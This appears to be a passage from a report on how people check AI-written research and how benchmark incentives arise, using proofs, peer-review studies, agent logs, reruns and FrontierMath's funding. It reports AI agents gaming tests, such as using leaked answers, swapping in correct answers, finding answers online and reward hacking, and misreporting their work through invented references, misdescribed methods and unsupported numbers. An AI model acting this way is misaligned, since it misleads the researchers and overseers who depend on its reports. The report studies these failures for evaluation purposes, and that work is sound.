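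*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates two checks. The kernel tests the proof, while a person who knows the field has to judge whether the formal statement means what the original problem meant. This second check already seems to be a bottleneck. A website called Left to Solve invites people to point their AI agents at 45,232 open problems. Number 10's personal blog post *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) reports that reviewers have classified many of the machine-checked submissions as answers to the wrong question. The post gives no error rate, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

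Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or worth knowing. It would have accepted a formal version of the uncredited solutions to Problem 2. Jiang and colleagues note that judging a research claim also requires a search for earlier work and an expert's opinion. The expert may care about more than the result. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding.

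### 722 manuscripts in a day

OpenAI tested the capacity of this system on 6 October 2026, when it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's October 2026 report, "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...". Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in "New Math from OpenAI", adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

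OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day over a sign error. That is 0.4%, but it counts only errors found within a day, so the true error rate could be much higher. A proof checker would catch a sign error in the middle of a proof, but not necessarily one in the statement of the theorem.

About 45% of the papers came with code that a proof checker can test, according to the Xena Project's November 2026 post "...and the proof is checked in Lean". Nobody needs to check the proofs in those roughly 325 papers by hand, but somebody still has to compare the formal statements with the original problems, which should take far less time than refereeing.

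The other 400 or so manuscripts need readers. In June, thirty referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about 1.5 person-days per solution. At that rate, 400 manuscripts would take about 600 person-days, and more if they are longer than First Proof's 12-page limit. Finding enough specialists in each field could be harder than paying them.

Grading a random sample would take much less work. First Proof's referees would need about 60 working days to grade 40 of the manuscripts that have no code. If they found no serious errors, the error rate among all such manuscripts would very likely be below about 7%. If they found five or six, readers would know to treat the rest as drafts.

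## Checking experiments and data analysis

Unlike a mathematical proof, which contains its own evidence, a report on an experiment only describes what happened. A reader who doubts the report has to check the agent's files, logs or code, the data, or the laboratory. The usual checks follow, roughly from least to most demanding, with examples from the dying catalyst.

| Check | What the checker needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
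|---|---|---|---|
| Read the paper | The text | Contradictions and weak arguments | Anything the paper leaves out |
| Trace each number | The result files | A number from the wrong reactor run | A bad experiment with accurate records |
| Read the logs | A record of the agent's steps | A clean-gas run that the agent left out | Work that left no record |
| Run the code again | Code, data and a computer | A score that the code doesn't produce | A mistake that the code repeats each time |
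| Repeat the analysis | The data and an independent analyst | A conclusion that depends on one analyst's choices | A faulty sulfur sensor |
| Do a new experiment | Samples, equipment and time | A wrong cause | Whatever the experiment can't tell apart |

### Reading the paper

Evaluators can measure how much a reviewer catches by planting errors in published papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Combining reviewers therefore helps a lot, but it also accumulates their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure.

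*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did measure false alarms. It describes a test of twelve systems on 30 astrophysics and machine-learning preprints containing 357 errors, and on clean copies of the same papers. The choice of model mattered most. With the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they detected. This may help explain why *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reaches a much gloomier conclusion than Litvak. The AI reviewers in that study failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given.

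Human reviewers can also miss flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

A reviewer who finds a real weakness may still not know how much it matters. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors, gives good evidence of this. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, dates it to 19 November 2026. The figures here come from Maier's (2026) detailed account, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

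One laboratory founded a journal for the agents, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Referees who saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly disclosed the limitation. If half of the drafts are broken, then

P(broken, if the referee objects) = 11 ÷ (11 + 10) ≈ 52%

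so the objection says almost nothing about whether the authors have fixed the problem. The agent that edited the journal wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

### Tracing each number to a record

A checker who has the agent's result files can look for the source of each number in the paper. Searching for the number alone doesn't work well, because an agent may save thousands of numbers and many will match by chance.

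*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark in which agents wrote 135 follow-up papers. Human annotators traced 211 reported results in a sample of these papers and found 53 without proper support. Of those, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and the other six were missing from the files. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of extra quantum operations, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds. A simple search of the files accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers.

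The team therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around it in the files:

score = shared words ÷ √(words in either place × words around the claim)

The program certifies a number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than those of up to ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched a file entry labelled as an entropy and scored 0.38. A result of 0.1000 in another passage matched 24 entries, but the best match was a software setting that scored 0.11, so the program didn't certify it.

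The program certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them (92%) were right. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of those it didn't certify were also right, so an uncertified number is a reason to look more closely, not evidence of misconduct. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised far more of the good numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7.

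This work also helps show whether GPT-6 Astra favoured its own papers when it judged *Into the Unknown*. The program, which doesn't use a language model, certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 8–17% in those of the other seven agents. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 papers, it also found those by OpenAI's agents the cleanest, but it passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 6. The ranking of the developers therefore seems fairly reliable, but the pass rates depend a lot on the judge.

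Keeping track of sources during the research is easier than searching for them later. The 936 agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. According to Maier, agents later recomputed a selection of headline findings from those files and reproduced all of them. A chemist with such a ledger could quickly confirm that a sulfur reading came from the right reactor, but could not tell from the ledger whether the sensor was working.

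### Reading the agent's logs

An agent's log records its instructions, its actions, the result of each action and often its reasoning. In the position paper *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (May 2026) argue that evaluators can't trust a score without reading the logs, because it may be too high or too low for reasons that aren't visible in the score alone.

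| Benchmark | What evaluators found | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (computer security) | Agents found the answers in online write-ups | Too high |
| SWE-Bench (software fixes) | Agents could look up a later version of the code | Too high |
| HCAST (software and research tasks) | The scoring program had a bug | 16% too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing papers) | The accepted range for numbers was too narrow | 17% too low for Claude Opus 4.5 |

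Their own example is the airline part of τ-Bench, which tests customer-service agents. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent would pass five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The removed tasks must therefore have averaged

2 × 20.8% − 40.0% = 1.6%

The correction is probably about right. Removing tasks that everybody fails raises any score, and the team did start its search with tasks that agents almost never passed. But the team then checked every task by hand, and a team at Amazon had independently flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks.

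Kirgis and colleagues reply to three objections to reading agents' logs. The first is that better benchmarks would make it unnecessary, but designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The second is that only the outcome matters, which is reasonable for a finished job but not for a test meant to predict how the agent will do on other jobs. The third is that reading long logs takes a lot of time and AI readers make mistakes. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty τ-Bench tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones. Its flags were still useful, because a person could then check 35 tasks instead of 50, a modest reduction.

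*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends deciding the purpose of the analysis first. The purpose affects which mistakes matter. Someone looking for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, can easily dismiss a few false alarms but must not miss a real case.

### Scoring the research process

Logs also make it possible to grade open-ended research without an answer key. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) grades how an agent handles evidence, without looking at its final score. An AI judge picks out what the agent believed, predicted and did, and must quote the log for each item. A program discards any quotation that isn't in the log word for word, then links each statement to the actions that tested it. Only a result from an action can support a statement, so an agent can't earn points by writing thoughtful remarks.

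Most of the scores have the form

score = opportunities taken ÷ opportunities offered

Each experiment is an opportunity for the agent to read the result and draw a conclusion. In one run, 33 of 59 checks changed the status of a claim the agent had made, and the agent properly read and judged 30 of its 62 experiments. The run's score for experiments is the average of these two fractions, 0.52. Reward hacking is scored separately as 1 ÷ (1 + number of instances), so a single instance lowers that score from 1 to 0.5.

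The team applied this to 119 existing runs. In a contest to train a small language model faster, only 16% of the results that agents called improvements beat the best result so far. In a set of chip-design tasks, the figure was 29%, slightly lower than the 31% for experiments on which the agents gave no verdict, so an agent's claim of improvement didn't make a real one more likely. In the training contest, 60% of follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real. Rerunning an unchanged program in that contest altered the result more than most of the agents' changes did, so the agents were mostly responding to random variation.

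The team tested the method by comparing its reward-hacking flags with independent auditors' rulings on one benchmark. The method flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the auditors had found cheating, but it flagged 23 of the 91 runs in total, so 13 of its flags had no matching ruling. Those 13 may not be false alarms, because the auditors looked for only two kinds of cheating, while the method also counts others, such as repeating a run and keeping the best result.

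The method works poorly when an agent doesn't write down its reasoning. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.08 for experiments, against 0.51 for the weaker GLM-5.2, but this may only be because its reasoning wasn't in the log. The method's only failure to catch a cheating run had a similar cause, a crucial script missing from the record. The method also makes a median of 652 calls to the judge per run, which is too many for use as a training reward.

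### Running the code again

Rerunning an agent's code tests whether it produces the reported result. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 AI-written papers from five systems, including their own. They reran each solution, looked for code that broke the rules of the task, checked that the references existed, and had a model compare the described method with the code.

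Only 42% of the worst system's papers passed the rerun. Across the four systems other than ScientistOne, the described method matched the code in 20% to 80% of papers, and up to 21% of references were to works that don't exist. None of ScientistOne's 337 references were invented, all 12 of its tested scores held up, and the method matched the code in 14 of its 15 papers. These results are very good, but the team built ScientistOne to meet the same standard that its audit measures, so an outside audit would be more convincing.

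A paper can misdescribe its method even when its score is reproducible. In their later article *Science One Framework*, Meng and Pfister (2026) mention papers that described sophisticated algorithms, such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", when the code followed a simple fixed rule. A rerun would reproduce the score, but the paper would still mislead readers about how to achieve it.

Human-written papers also fail this check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies about language models, in which none of the studies whose code ran was fully reproduced.

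Running code also makes reviews more useful. One of the 936 agents, acting as a guest editor, turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 they had called minor. The labels were therefore informative, but the referees had underrated some serious problems.

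Reading the code without running it can help too. During a pause in refereeing, the journal's editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent saw the editor's warning, checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all.

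### Careful work with few new ideas

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that research by AI agents was more rigorous than research by humans but introduced far fewer novel concepts.

In a blinded comparison with 202 human preprints, the agents' papers scored about two points higher out of ten for rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. But their overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, whose agents followed a structured procedure for replicating results. The judges were two Gemini models that read only the text, and the same study found that all 21 text-only judging set-ups it tested failed a simple check with scrambled text.

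The shortage of ideas is clearer in continual learning, the study of how models can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Of 125 agent studies on the subject, 20% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. Only 11% of the agent studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of the human papers. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the human papers were all accepted at major conferences, which favour novelty, but selection alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

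### Why a reproducible number can support a wrong conclusion

Suppose an agent reports a strong correlation between sulfur readings and the catalyst's loss of activity. The chemist reruns the code and gets the same correlation to six decimals. But the sulfur readings rose over several weeks in the reactor, as did the platinum particle size, the amount of surface carbon and the age of the pump, so all of them would correlate with the loss of activity. Rerunning the code can't show which of them, if any, caused the loss, because it repeats the same calculation on the same data.

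*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that studied whether embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text) improved a model's predictions. A reviewer reran everything and got an identical paper. But the agent had also planned controls, such as shuffling the embeddings to remove their meaning, and these changed the result as much as the real embeddings did. The agent had written a rule in advance for qualifying its claim in this situation, but the draft's abstract did not follow it. After review, the agent wrote that "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established".

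Agents also read too much into negative results. Of the 936 studies, 552 reported a null result in the abstract, and 68% of these abstracts treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. For example, an experiment with three catalyst samples could easily miss a real effect of sulfur.

### Repeating the analysis independently

The Center for Open Science distinguishes reproducibility (the same data and analysis give the same result) from robustness (the result survives other reasonable analyses of the same data). Replication tests the finding with new data.

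An audit of Kosmos was close to a robustness test. Kosmos, a system from FutureHouse and its sister company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad objective and spends up to 12 hours analysing data and reading papers. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three of the system's reports and asked scientists to check each one through their own analysis or literature search, without seeing Kosmos's code or sources.

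| Type of statement | Accurate | Number, worked out from the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. The difference still matters, because a conclusion usually needs several statements to be right. If one depends on three pieces of analysis and one interpretation, and errors are independent, then

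P(all correct) = 0.855³ × 0.579 ≈ 36%

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) used a tougher test, comparing the genes Kosmos had picked with random ones. Kosmos had proposed that five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells respond to radiation. In data from four kinds of cell, 76% of random sets of five genes had a correlation at least as strong, so the claim had no support. The gene CDO1 did far better, since only 0.4% of random genes matched its correlation with another radiation response. A set of 12 genes for predicting the return of prostate cancer gave an uncertain result. The chemist could run a similar test by comparing sulfur with other readings that rose over the same weeks.

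Kosmos is now an old system, and newer ones may interpret data better, but the null results in the 936-agent study suggest that interpretation was still a weakness a year later.

### The cost of expert time

Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for one data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. If each check took as long, the 55 analysis statements and 28 literature claims would need

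55 × 2 + 28 × 0.25 = 117 hours

or about three working weeks. By the same assumptions, a Kosmos run does about four months of work, so checking everything could still be worthwhile. But it uses up a good part of the saving, and the expert also has to decide whether the findings matter.

Experts can save much of this time by choosing which statements to check. An expert short of time should probably start with the 19 interpretations, which were 19% of the statements but contained 8 of the 21 errors (38%).

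AI doesn't yet seem to make checking research easy. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared teams that checked whether social-science results were reproducible. AI-assisted teams had no measurable advantage over human-only teams and found fewer major errors. AI working alone had a 37% reproduction rate, which would be useful for papers that nobody would otherwise check. Physics may be harder, since *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that no agent tested on the PRBench benchmark reproduced a physics paper from start to finish.

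A test of AI systems that replicate studies should include some false findings, or a system could do well by agreeing with every paper. ReplicatorBench, from the Center for Open Science, includes such findings from the social and behavioural sciences. It also requires agents to commit to a plan before they analyse the data.

### When a laboratory test settles the question

Some questions need new measurements, no matter how good the analysis is. Kosmos analyzed data on chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones. But the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present, and a chemical can build up because the brain makes more of it or uses less of it. Deciding between these explanations would take measurements over time.

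New data from other researchers can sometimes replace an experiment. Kosmos generated an explanation for why certain neurons are vulnerable in old age, and the pattern behind it appeared again in another group's data, though the effect was smaller. This supports the pattern well but doesn't prove that it harms the neurons.

A laboratory result is most decisive when it would have been very unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose the chemist gives the sulfur hypothesis a 40% chance, and thinks the catalyst would survive in clean gas 90% of the time if sulfur is the cause and 5% of the time if it isn't. If the catalyst survives, then

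P(sulfur, if it survives) = (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 92%

If the clean-gas reactor also ran cooler, the catalyst might survive half the time even if sulfur was harmless. The probability that sulfur causes the failure would then rise only to 55%, so an experiment that didn't control temperature would provide little evidence. The chemist could strengthen the result by showing that the catalyst fails when sulfur is put back into the gas, and by repeating both tests with fresh samples. These experiments would show that sulfur causes the failure under those conditions, but not how. Sulfur might block the surface or make the platinum particles merge.

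Laboratories can't test every claim, so somebody has to choose among them. Torres describes a recent protein-design contest, run by Anthropic and Adaptyv, in which an AI prompt determined which entries went to the laboratory. Testing only the chosen entries wouldn't show whether the selection was good, as with the AI co-scientist's tournament.

A new experiment can take less of a researcher's time than reanalyzing existing results. The clean-gas test may take weeks, but the chemist might spend only a day or two working on it. A full independent analysis of the agent's report could take much more of the chemist's time and still leave the cause uncertain. For the catalyst, it would therefore make sense to start the clean-gas test first and read the logs during the run.

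## How commercial incentives affect which abilities are measured

A clean-gas test takes weeks and answers one question about one catalyst. A company that releases a new model every few months needs a faster way to show that the model has improved, with results that buyers, investors and job applicants can understand without knowing any chemistry. Critics suspect that these needs determine which abilities developers measure as much as the difficulty of grading research does.

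### From a sales need to a harder test

The suspected chain has six steps:

1. A developer wants a simple number that shows its model is better than the last one, or than a rival's.
2. Automatic scoring is cheap and easy to repeat, so the developer prefers tasks that a program or another model can grade.
3. The developer builds such tests or pays others to build them.
4. It trains its models to do better on tasks of this kind.
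5. Scores rise, and the developer advertises them.
6. Once scores are near the maximum, the test can't show further progress, so the developer looks for a harder test of the same kind.

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced FrontierScience, a benchmark in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI said that expert grading of each answer would be ideal but "is not scalable", so it designed the grading for a model to do. It wanted harder tests partly because GPQA scores had risen from 39% to 92% in two years. It also called the benchmark a "north star" that would help it see where its models needed to improve, which is fair evidence that such tests guide its work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's marketing for its o3 model featured a chart of FrontierMath scores.

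The rest of the case for commercial influence is inference, because outsiders don't know whether OpenAI chose these tests to impress investors or because its engineers found them useful. Developers certainly train on checkable tasks, but they may not train for any particular benchmark. A university group with nothing to sell would also want cheap scoring and replace a test that every model passes.

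Cheap scoring matters more to some people than to others, because

total cost = cost of building the test + number of runs × cost of grading a run

Suppose a checkable benchmark costs $1 million to build and almost nothing to grade, while an expert-graded test costs $100,000 to build and $50,000 per run. A commenter on the January 2025 LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The $50,000 is roughly what First Proof's 60 person-days of refereeing would cost at $800 a day.

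| Number of runs | Checkable test | Expert-graded test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0 million | $0.15 million |
| 18 | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 100 | $1.0 million | $5.1 million |

Someone testing one model once should hire experts, but a developer comparing a hundred versions during training should build a checkable test, even if it never advertises the score.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI's use of FrontierMath is the clearest case of a developer advertising its score on a test it had paid for. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. It acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3 and a FrontierMath score of about 25%. A month later, according to Fortune (2025), an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's support.

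Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a holdout set for independent tests. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

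Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied to the LessWrong post that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors who the funder was. Epoch's contract prevented it from naming the funder but not from telling contributors that an AI company was involved, and Epoch had told only some of them that. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

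Several commenters replied that a developer can benefit from a benchmark without training on its problems. If it can run the benchmark whenever it likes, it can try many versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. OpenAI staff denied having used the benchmark to guide the development of o3.

The holdout set offers a partial check. If OpenAI's models did much better on the 250 problems with visible solutions than on the other 50, that would be suspicious. But 50 is a small number. For a model that scores 25%, the standard error of the difference (its typical size by chance alone) is

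√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

so a gap of less than about 13 points could easily be luck, even if the two sets were equally hard.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. OpenAI meanwhile commissioned a set of even harder problems, which fits the last step of the chain. However, OpenAI didn't come up with the benchmark. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had funded a pilot, and Epoch approached several possible funders before reaching a deal with OpenAI. OpenAI's money determined the project's size, which may be the more common way for a developer to influence what evaluators measure.

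### OpenAI's own science tests

FrontierScience is useful for comparison because one developer built both parts, one with short answers and the other with more open questions. The figures below come from *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

| | Olympiad part | Research part |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions | 100 | 60 |
| Question writers | 42 former olympiad medallists and coaches | 45 scientists |
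| Expected answer | A number, formula or short phrase | An explanation with several steps |
| Grading | Comparison with the correct answer | Rubric worth 10 points, with 7 needed to pass |
| GPT-5.2's score | 77% | 25% |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that making answers easy to verify often makes questions less open-ended. The olympiad part also has less biology than physics or chemistry, because biology questions are harder to reduce to a number or an expression. The research part, which uses rubrics, has equal numbers of questions in all three subjects. This is direct evidence that the need for easy checking changes what a test covers, but it suggests that the cause is the difficulty of measurement rather than sales.

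The research part is also less open than its name suggests. One sample question asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms affects a nickel-containing dye, and answers earn points for specific facts, such as how one reaction joins the molecules together. A similar question about the catalyst might ask how sulfur deactivates platinum and give a point for describing the bond, but it wouldn't ask the model to find out whether sulfur was the cause. OpenAI itself notes that FrontierScience doesn't test whether models can generate new hypotheses or work with real experimental systems.

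The 52-point difference between GPT-5.2's two FrontierScience scores depends on where the pass mark is, so it doesn't measure how much worse the model was at research. For example, OpenAI reports that the best model on LifeSciBench, a rubric-graded test from June 2026, earned 57.6% of the points but reached the 70% pass mark on only 36.1% of the tasks. A more informative result from FrontierScience is that GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, both now old models, tied at 25% on the research part, so GPT-5.2 brought no visible gain there.

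OpenAI also discarded some questions that its own models could answer. This puts its models at a disadvantage compared with rivals', which is a strange choice for a company that only wanted a flattering chart. (It does leave more room for later scores to rise.)

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark that is closer to daily research. BioBasicsBench has 100 routine tasks from laboratories that work with biological samples. OpenAI built it because scientists choose the clearest images for their papers, so tests based on published figures may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary work. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, the tasks come from experiments by Ligo, an enzyme design company. The agent has to read the data, notice errors and judge whether the evidence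 supports a conclusion.

GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, GPT-6 Astra told two patterns apart correctly but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong bacterial colony. In another, it overcounted colonies by about 12% because it included some empty spots. OpenAI warned that a higher score doesn't make a model's laboratory judgement reliable. Its announcement is partly an advertisement, with one section on GPT-6 Astra's improvements, but another section describes where models still fall short.

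BioBasicsBench is a real step towards testing the abilities needed for the dying catalyst problem, since a large part of that problem is judging whether the evidence is sufficient. But in the benchmark, someone else has already chosen the question and run the experiments.

Two days later, a group led mainly by universities published AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), a test in which seven models ran experiments themselves in two automated laboratories. DeepTech reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 at finding good recipes in simulation but 16.46 with real equipment. The simulation, though cheaper to run, was therefore a poor substitute for the laboratory work.

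The 4,079 real experiments took 46,626 minutes of machine time, or about 11 minutes each, even though the team had chosen fast and cheap ones. At that rate, the 800,000 attempts in the training run imagined earlier would take one instrument about 17 years. Even a well-intentioned developer could find that hard to pay for.

### Weak tests with nothing to sell

Commercial incentives do not fully explain weak benchmarks, since tests from people with no product to sell do not seem much better. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles about language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, where both universities and companies publish. They examined construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. They called for better practice and published a checklist for benchmark builders. They warn that a weak link between a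 task and the ability it stands for can lead to poorly supported claims, misdirected research and bad policy.

A review of 445 benchmarks suggests that poor construct validity is a problem across the field and so is not only a product of marketing. The review doesn't show how much marketing adds to the problem. Researchers could find out by recording who funded each benchmark and comparing those funded by AI developers with the rest.

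*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two standard checks to 56 benchmarks: whether tests of the same ability give similar results (convergent validity) and whether tests of different abilities give different results (discriminant validity). For FrontierScience, scores on the research part should follow experts' grades of real research more closely than they follow olympiad scores. If they mostly followed olympiad scores, the research part would mainly be measuring olympiad ability at a higher difficulty.

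### Famous problems as a benchmark

In some ways, a solution to a famous open problem is better evidence of a model's ability than a benchmark score. The model can't have seen the answer in training, and outside mathematicians can check the proof. Such a solution is also more newsworthy. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* describes AI companies as racing to solve the highest-profile problems to demonstrate what their models can do.

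Many mathematicians object to this use of their field. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, criticizes companies for using solved problems to advertise their products and as misleading measures of general reasoning. It says developers favor mathematics because proof checkers give them "an effectively unlimited source of feedback" for training. It adds that this strategy often assumes that skill at proving theorems will transfer to reasoning in general, which is disputed.

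The group also fears that mathematicians will start to choose questions because AI can answer them. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* describes a related worry, that companies may pick problems that show off their models but matter little to mathematics. Both are predictions, and neither source measures how often such choices happen.

In September 2026, days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The proxy used to work well because anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea, which others could study, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists complain that AI solutions are often rushed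 out without a proper write-up or references to earlier work. A solved problem is now weaker evidence that anyone has learned something, though it is still excellent evidence that a model can solve problems.

In the satirical post *Why are we even doing all this?*, the physicist Gambhir (2026) calls OpenAI's 722 manuscripts a marketing gimmick ahead of a public share offering. The timing alone can't prove this accusation about motive.

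Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but didn't sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum of mathematicians. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and Gowers doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. For them, a solution is a large part of the goal and not merely a proxy for it. (Gowers discloses free and early access to OpenAI's models, but no payment.)

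In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that standards of understanding have always changed, that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that finding famous problems easy for machines would itself be a discovery. In the second response, the researcher M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding, but points out that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers, so AI companies took over a proxy that mathematicians were already using.

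Gowers and Nguyen make good arguments for valuing the solutions. But solving these problems doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile question, because people had made the problems famous long before any model tried them.

### The case for the developers

Without shared tests, developers could call their models brilliant researchers, and nobody could easily contradict them. A fixed test makes the claim specific enough to be proved wrong. Outside testers can remain critical even after taking a developer's money. Epoch, which OpenAI paid to build FrontierMath, reported this autumn that OpenAI's best models didn't meet its standard for an employee's work.

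Developers also pay for less constrained tests. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5's changes to a procedure for copying DNA made the procedure 79 times more efficient in a real laboratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of two exploratory tests from November. In Bio-Probe, a model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support given hypotheses. The test uses 21 results from seven academics. In EUREKA-Bench, a model develops a new method for a prediction task in biology, and OpenAI grades the method's accuracy and novelty separately.

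Even when a developer tries to move beyond work that is easy to check, it tends to choose the open-ended tasks that are easiest to check. OpenAI wants EUREKA-Bench to measure open-ended creativity, but uses tasks whose results it can verify. The DNA experiment also had a single number to improve. These tests are still good evidence against the view that developers measure only what is easy.

The market is another check, since a research tool that gives bad advice should lose customers. This works well for the catalyst, because if the tool blames sulfur and the next batch fails in clean gas, the chemist will notice and may cancel the subscription. It works much less well for a literature review or a null result, because the customer may never learn it was wrong. Market pressure is therefore weakest for the errors that reviewers are also likely to miss.

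### Separating incentives from difficulty

It is hard to tell whether an ability is measured because it is easy to check or because it is easy to advertise, since abilities that are easy to check are often easy to advertise too. But some abilities have only one of these properties.

| | Easy to advertise | Hard to advertise |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | Solving olympiad problems | Reporting numbers that match the result files |
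| Expensive to check | Discovering a new drug | Finding out why one catalyst died |

If difficulty explains the gap, we would expect developers to test and improve the two abilities that are cheap to test at about the same rate, and to neglect the two that are expensive to test. If incentives explain it, olympiad scores should improve faster than accurate reporting, and drug discovery should get much more attention than the catalyst. Researchers could compare these explanations by counting the tests of each kind that developers fund and tracking how quickly scores improve. They would have to choose the pairs of abilities carefully, since one may be harder to learn than the other even if both are cheap to test.

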